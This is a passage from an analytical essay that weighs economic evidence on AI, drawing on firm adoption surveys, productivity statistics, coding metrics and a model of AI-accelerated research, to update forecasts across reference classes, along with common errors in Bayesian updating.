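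Revenue growth helps separate hyped technologies from the other two classes, but it can't separate those two from each other. An industry that earned 0.2% of GDP and tripled its revenue every year would be larger than the whole economy within six years, so growth has to slow soon whichever class is the right guide. The two classes imply different sizes for the industry when growth slows, and nobody can observe that size yet.

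The Census Bureau asks American firms every two weeks whether they have used AI. *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a table of the results by the consultancy Kent Applied, shows use rising from 17.3% of firms with employees in the survey ending in mid-November 2025 to 24.6% in the one ending in early October 2026. At that pace, half of firms would be using AI by about the end of 2029.

The longer record is harder to interpret because the Bureau has changed its question twice. Willison (2026), in *The U.S. Census Bureau and “Super Intelligence”*, explains that until November 2025 the Bureau asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services". About 12% of firms with at least 250 employees said yes in September 2025. The Bureau then asked about any business function, and the figure for large firms was around 30% by February 2026 and 40% by October. The new wording probably caused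 much of the jump from 12% to 30% in five months. Since October 2026 the survey has asked about "Super Intelligence", as an executive order requires. Kent Applied's first two figures with that wording are 24.2% and 25.0%.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo published a chart of the old series in which AI use at large companies seemed to be falling, but a year later use was clearly rising. A forecaster could easily have moved weight towards the reference class of hyped technologies because of that dip.

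A firm counts as an AI user even if it hardly uses AI. Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026), in *Firm Data on AI*, surveyed nearly 6,000 senior executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia. They found that 69% of firms use AI and that more than two thirds of executives use it regularly, but for an average of only 1.5 hours a week.

Even light use by a quarter of firms is fairly strong evidence against the worst outcomes for a hyped technology. Supersonic airliners and blockchain never came close to that level of use. But adoption is weak evidence either way about a transition to a new growth mode, because in Hanson's account a new mode can begin in a small part of the economy while most firms carry on as before.

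### Official productivity statistics

American output per hour grew at an annual rate of 3.6% in the third quarter of 2026, according to Mutikani's *US worker productivity surges in third quarter*. Quarterly figures vary a lot, and the increase over the whole year was 2.1%. Mutikani writes that economists and policymakers are still hoping for large gains from AI.

The Tribune's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) gives average growth of 2.2% a year since late 2019, compared with 1.5% from 2007 to 2019. The difference of 0.7 percentage points would be a moderate effect if AI had caused all of it, but that is very unlikely because ChatGPT appeared three years into the faster period. The same release put workers' share of output at 53%, the lowest since the series began in 1947. This is weaker evidence for a transition than it might look. We would expect the share to fall if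 machines were replacing people, but it has been falling since about 2000, and AI can't explain most of that decline.

The figures also change after publication. On 25 November 2026, three weeks after the productivity release, the government raised its estimate of annualized third-quarter GDP growth from 3.4% to 4.3%. Rio Times' *US Third Quarter Growth Revised Up to 4.3%* (2026) attributes the change largely to new data on software prices. If hours worked stay the same, a revision of that size adds about 0.2 points to productivity growth over the year, not far below the 0.3 points at which an effect counts as moderate.

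A simple calculation shows how slowly these statistics separate the classes. Suppose annual productivity growth varies around its trend with a standard deviation of one percentage point, and AI raises the trend by *d* points. If growth in some year falls exactly on the higher trend, the likelihood ratio in favour of the higher trend is

e^(*d*²/2).

| AI adds, in points a year | Likelihood ratio from one year | Years to reach a ratio of 10 |
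| --- | --- | --- |
| 0.3 | 1.05 | about 50 |
| 1 | 1.6 | about 5 |
| 3 | 90 | 1 |

We would therefore see a large effect in productivity statistics almost as soon as it arrived, but we could hardly detect a small one. The table also makes detection look easier than it is, because its figures are calculated as if we knew what growth would have been without AI.

Surveying firms avoids the national accounts but relies on executives' impressions. Yotzov and colleagues surveyed executives, and nine in ten said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firm over the past three years. On average, they expected it to raise productivity by 1.4% over the next three years, or just under 0.5 points a year. That would be a moderate effect, but it is a forecast and shouldn't count as an observation. The lack of effects so far could mean either that AI will disappoint or that its effects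 will take a long time to appear.

### Coding activity and finished software

Programming is a likely place for AI to have an early effect. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes how the company's staff went from copying short pieces of code out of chatbots to using agents that write and edit entire files. The most striking figures on AI and programming come from AI companies, and all those in this table are self-reported.

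| Measure | Result | Reported by |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Median researcher's daily spending on AI at OpenAI | from almost nothing in February 2026 to about $600 in late August | OpenAI |
| Share of Anthropic's code that Claude writes | 80%, up from under 5% | Anthropic |
| Lines of code merged per engineer per day at Anthropic | about 8 times as many in mid-2026 as in 2024 | Anthropic |
| Anthropic staff's estimate of their own speed-up | about 4 times | Anthropic |
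| Technical workers' estimate of their own speed-up | 1.4 to 2 times | METR's survey |

The spending figure comes from a chart that Willison (2026) reproduces, and the 80% comes from *RSI Is the New AGI*. Cunningham and colleagues collect the other three. METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.

Spending measures input and lines of code measure activity, not how much finished software people use. More code can mean more features, but it can also mean more to check, repair and throw away. The gains are smaller on measures closer to finished work. Engineers at Anthropic merged eight times as much code, but staff there thought they were getting about four times as much done, and technical workers in METR's survey reported at most a twofold speed-up.

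Even these lower figures may be too high. In an early 2025 experiment by METR, AI made experienced programmers slower, although they believed it had made them faster. The tools have improved a great deal since then, so the result is weak evidence of how much AI speeds up programmers today, but it is a good reason to distrust people's estimates of how much AI speeds up their own work.

The history of electric motors would lead us to expect roughly this pattern, a big rise in code with a much smaller rise in useful output. A transition would need a large rise in finished output at some point. The gap is therefore weak evidence that AI belongs with general-purpose technologies rather than transitions, and the evidence would be stronger if the gap lasted for years.

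### How far AI speeds up AI research

Evidence about AI research is the most useful for separating those two classes, since no earlier general-purpose technology could do the research that improved it. Cunningham and colleagues model this as a loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, and more capable AI helps to find better algorithms. The loop can keep accelerating, without more researchers or more computing power, if

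return to research × gain in research effort from more capable AI × gain in capability from better algorithms > 1.

They put the return to research at 1, because algorithms become about three times as efficient each year while research effort (staff and computing power) also roughly triples. They put the gain in capability from better algorithms at about 6.5, measured on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. The remaining term, the increase in AI research productivity from each extra point on the index, must then be above 1/6.5, or about 15%.

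To see whether it does, they compare two Anthropic models. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025. At that time, studies had not clearly found that AI helped programmers at all. If staff now work four times as fast, the gain per point is 4^(1/16) − 1, or about 9%. This is below the threshold, and Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. A speed-up of 1.4 to 2 times, as in METR's survey, would give only 2 to 4% per point.

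A loop below the threshold can still speed up research considerably. At 9% per point, its strength is about 0.56, so each round of improvement leads to another that is 56% as large. The rounds add up to 1/(1 − 0.56), or 2.3 times the progress that the same researchers and computers would make without the loop. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) also says that rapid progress can occur without self-amplification.

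The conclusion depends heavily on the inputs. Cunningham and colleagues also cite an estimate that algorithms become ten times as efficient each year. With that figure, the return to research is about 2.1 and the threshold falls to 7%, below the 9% estimate. But OpenAI says coding agents' share of its research computing grew a hundredfold in six months. If research effort is growing much faster than threefold a year, the return is lower and the threshold higher. In a note on the paper by two of its authors, METR (2026) calls the calibration "very loose" and says a substantial acceleration can't be ruled out. The 9% is also an average since early 2025, and the gain per point appears to be rising. Anthropic reports that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than human researchers 64% of the time in April 2026, compared with 50% for its 2025 models.

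The loop might stall for several reasons even if it passed the threshold. *An Apple-Picking Model of AI R&D* (Cunningham and Shetty, 2026) compares an AI agent to a robot that helps to pick apples. If the robot can only reach the low branches, it will work quickly at first and then run out of fruit it can reach. AI may also improve only part of the process. If two steps each use half the computing power and AI reduces one step's use to zero, efficiency doubles and then stops rising. There may also be too little computing power for experiments.

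A lasting acceleration might also be limited to work that computers can check, such as programming and mathematics. AI research would then speed up, while AI affected most of the economy as an ordinary general-purpose technology would. Acceleration in AI research is therefore weaker evidence for a large economic effect than for further progress in AI.

Suppose one person thinks a loop that is still too weak but getting stronger is twice as probable under transitions as under the other classes, and another thinks it is half as probable. Starting from 9.6%, the first ends up with a 17% chance of a large effect and the second with 5%. The published estimates don't show which of them is right.

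### Why early evidence is weak

Hanson's example, in which output grows enormously between 2041 and 2047, shows how late a transition could appear in the statistics. The new mode raises the growth rate by less than 0.4% of its previous value in 2040 and by 6% in 2041. If growth had been 3% a year, those increases would be about 0.01 and 0.2 percentage points. Statisticians could not detect the first, and the second is about as large as the 2026 revision to American output.

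A forecaster in that world who followed the official figures until 2040 would have had no reason to favor growth-mode transitions over electricity as a reference class. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* finds something similar in AI research, where the self-improvement loop can become self-amplifying before any acceleration is visible. A slower transition than Hanson's would give more warning, because the new mode would affect growth for longer before it took over.

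Hanson expects a new growth mode to begin in a small, fast-growing sector, so such a sector might give earlier warning. AI looks like one if its revenue triples each year, which means doubling about every seven and a half months. But nearly all such sectors slow down without starting a transition, so the likelihood ratio for this evidence should be only a little above 1.

One objection is that this protects the forecast of a transition from any evidence against it. If growth stays at 2%, the forecast's supporters can say every year until 2050 that the new mode is still too small to see.

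The objection is partly right. A forecaster who doesn't count data that show little change as evidence against a transition must also give little weight to today's revenue and adoption figures as evidence for one. The forecaster must also lower the weight on a transition as years pass without a visible one. Suppose a transition is equally likely to become visible in any year from 2027 to 2050. If none is visible by the end of 2038, half of the possible years have passed, and a weight of 10% should fall to about 5%.

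The forecaster should also write down in advance what each class predicts. The next table gives illustrative predictions from each class for average American productivity growth from 2027 to 2029.

| Growth per year | If hyped technologies are the right guide | If general-purpose technologies are | If transitions are | Weight on transitions afterwards |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Under 2% | 55% | 40% | 35% | 8% |
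| 2 to 3% | 40% | 50% | 45% | 9.7% |
| Over 3% | 5% | 10% | 20% | 21% |

If fast growth would raise the weight on transitions from 10% to 21%, slow growth must lower it. The reduction is small because slow growth is likely under every class. Averaged over the three outcomes by probability, the final weight is still 10%. If a forecaster's weight would rise under every outcome, the forecaster has made a mistake in the table.

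### Errors in updating

Counting the same fact several times can distort the weights more than misjudging any single likelihood. Anthropic's figures for code written by Claude, lines merged, staff productivity and research decisions all describe one company's experience with its own models. If each of the four has a likelihood ratio of 2 in favour of transitions, a forecaster who treats them as independent gets a combined ratio of 16 and raises the weight on transitions from 10% to 64%. Treating them as a single observation raises it to 18%, which is probably closer to the truth. Revenue and adoption also overlap, because the firms that adopt AI are the customers who pay for it.

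People can also bias the update by choosing the likelihoods after seeing the data. When productivity grows by 3.6% in a quarter, someone who expects a transition can easily decide that a transition made this probable, and a sceptic can decide that such quarters are common. The sceptic has a better case here, since growth for the whole year was only 2.1%, but neither has learned anything if they would have explained a bad quarter just as easily.

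Some forecasters switch reference classes when a forecast fails. For example, a forecaster might expect AI to repeat the industrial revolution, see no acceleration by 2030, and then say that AI was like electricity all along and the gains are late. Moving weight to general-purpose technologies is correct in this case, but the likelihoods the forecaster wrote down beforehand should determine how much. Otherwise the forecaster can keep predicting large effects, changing the reason each time, without ever losing confidence. The same applies to a sceptic who said that firms would never use AI and now says that they use it without benefit.

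A forecaster may also invent a new class to fit what has happened, such as technologies that transform programming and little else. Adding a class is fine, but the forecaster has to take its weight from the existing classes and can't increase that weight because the class fits the data that prompted it.
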